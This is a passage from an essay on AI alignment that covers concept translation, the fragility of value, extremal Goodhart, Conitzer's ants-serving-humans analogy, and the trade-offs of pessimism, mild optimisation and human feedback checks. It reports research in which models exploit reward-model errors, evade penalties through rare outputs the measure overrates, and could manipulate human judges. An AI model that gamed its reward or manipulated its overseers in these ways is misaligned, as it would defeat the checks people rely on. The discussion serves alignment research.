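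Wentworth attributes to Yudkowsky the view that a system that cared about keeping humans around would care about whatever fit its own concept of "humans". That concept might fit everyone alive today and also fit something that takes fewer resources to maintain and that we would not consider human. The translation between its concept and ours would seem fine until a powerful system optimised hard enough to find the difference, and then everyone would die. Wentworth agrees that disaster would be very likely if natural abstractions failed, and puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right about natural abstractions at perhaps 10–20%.

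Yudkowsky's reply is less sweeping than that summary. He expects some overlap in concepts used only to predict the natural world, such as electrons, and less in concepts tied to what a system can do. He expects the least overlap in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them, and he considers human values heavily reflective. One of his examples of a reflective concept is "easy to understand", and a system that never experiences effort might have nothing like it. He also suspects that more of the disagreement is over whether machine learning can reliably aim a system at any chosen concept, even one it has. Wentworth doubts that they disagree about this, because he doesn't expect current training methods to do it either.

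One commenter extends the argument that predicting people requires modelling what they value. Knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps someone predict students' mistakes, and working out what people are trying to say might similarly help a system predict their muddled attempts to state their values. But the commenter sees no reason why the system's own goals should resemble those values.

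Representing human values also does not determine what happens when a system optimises. The translation theorem applies to a particular probability distribution, and a powerful optimiser changes which states occur. Suppose a system learns to match a philosopher's verdicts by tracking the sound waves in her study. The match is perfect while she is there, but once she leaves, the system still has a well-defined target, which has nothing to do with her opinions. Wentworth's hypothesis makes this outcome less likely, because a system that represents the philosopher's views can track those instead. But the problem in the hot ceiling example arose even though the agent and the people in the room had exactly the same concept of average temperature, because a faithful translation preserves any gap between a concept and what people wanted from it.

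### Slightly different values

Yudkowsky has also argued that value is fragile, meaning that losing a single component could make the future worthless. A system with every human value except the dislike of boredom might replay one ideal experience for ever, and one that lacked only the value people place on contact with reality might put everyone in a simulation.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this claim in *An even deeper atheism*. He describes extremal Goodhart as the closest thing to a formal argument for it that he has seen. Two sets of values may agree about familiar options, but a hard search covers far more options. If the two sets are unrelated over that wider range, we should expect the option that slightly wrong values rank highest to be only as good as a random one by the right values. Carlsmith notes that the argument is incomplete without an account of when and why the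 agreement breaks down. The table supports his caution, since an imperfect measure led to ever better states when its errors were normal and independent.

If the argument works, it also applies between people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept ideal experiences in a simulation, so by Yudkowsky's standard their values would ruin the future. In most everyday cases, classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness and minimise suffering, agree with negative utilitarians, who care only about suffering. Given unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might empty it. The writer Scott Alexander compares moral systems to railway lines that share a track through the city and then end in different towns.

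Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that people should trust nobody else with power, not even their own future selves. Carlsmith thinks that many people would use power in ways others would judge far better than the reasoning implies. He suggests using the human case as a test, since if small differences between people turn out not to be disastrous, that may tell us something about AI systems.

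### Ants in charge of humans

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers values that are exactly what their owners intended but give no guidance in new domains, whereas fragility concerns values that are slightly wrong. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and presents the results as memoirs by the humans.

In the first memoir, humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters, as the ants would want. Then a disease kills many of the ants. Ants have no concept of infection, so their instructions to the humans don't cover it, and the humans keep building bridges while the colonies collapse. In the second, the humans are free to use their intelligence, and killing anteaters gives them satisfaction. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the anteaters beside ant colonies so that they can kill the anteaters. Some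 ants get eaten each time. The ants could not have forbidden this in advance and cannot understand it afterwards, because they have no concept of a farm.

The analogy assumes an extreme gap between minds, and Conitzer acknowledges that many researchers may be thinking of less extreme systems. Unlike ants, people can learn new concepts, as physicists did with quantum mechanics. But the analogy shows how a concept can be perfectly clear and still not cover the options that matter most.

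### What caution costs

One response is to keep an optimiser within the range where people have tested their concepts. Designers can do this by giving unfamiliar options low scores, an approach called pessimism. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, pessimistic selection can do better than taking the highest-scoring of several answers. But caution also rules out good options. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a language model trained against a pessimistic reward model did worse when the training also penalised it for departing from its starting behaviour.

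The loss is much greater in Conitzer's ant example. When the humans may take only actions the ants would recognise, they can lead infected ants away from the colony but cannot develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies die. Staying within a concept's range of validity also requires knowing where that range ends, and we have no estimate of this for concepts such as harm, as we do for some physical theories.

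Designers can instead optimise mildly, for example by choosing at random among options that are good enough, or by taking the best of ten options instead of the best of a million. With the heavy-tailed errors in the table, it is best to stop at a score of about 3, but with normal errors, stopping there gives up most of the available value. The right stopping point depends on how common extreme errors are, and ordinary cases provide little evidence about that.

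Mild optimisation also fails if the measure overrates outputs that are already common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this in a small model with a starting true reward of 0.31. When the measure overrated rare bad outputs, strong optimisation raised true reward to about 0.67 and then lowered it to 0.40, while a mild method ended at 0.60. When the measure overrated a common output, the mild method ended with a measured reward of 0.87 and a true reward of 0.04. Kwa and colleagues found a related problem with penalties for departing from a starting model. If the measure's errors have heavy tails, a system can behave normally almost all the time but very occasionally produce an output that the measure vastly overrates. Its average measured reward is then huge, and it incurs almost no penalty.

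A third possibility is to treat leaving the tested range as a signal to consult people, who would have to be available often. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tested a reward model that learned only numerical scores from a more expert model. Within 200 steps, the model being trained began to exploit the reward model's errors. Fresh scores from the expert corrected the reward model, but the next round of training soon led to exploitation again. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining on human feedback slows this process with diminishing returns. Wang and colleagues replaced the learned reward with a more reliable score on randomly chosen answers and penalised the model for exploiting errors. Checking 20% of answers with small penalties worked better than checking 2% with large ones, and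 rare checks with severe penalties were barely better than no checks. Frequent checks are easier to arrange when another model does them than when each one takes an anaesthetist's time.

People also need to understand what they are being asked. The commenter who raised the example of smiling faces points out that a human judge may assess ordinary proposals well and still be helpless against one containing superhumanly clever manipulation. In Conitzer's last memoir, humans can accelerate ants to nearly the speed of light, so that the ants live to see other colonies develop at high speed. No ant can say whether it would want this. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences studies the little that ants can communicate, argues about how to interpret it, and approves the flights. Conitzer doubts that there is an answer to what the ants would want, because an ant that understood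 the question would no longer be much like an ant.
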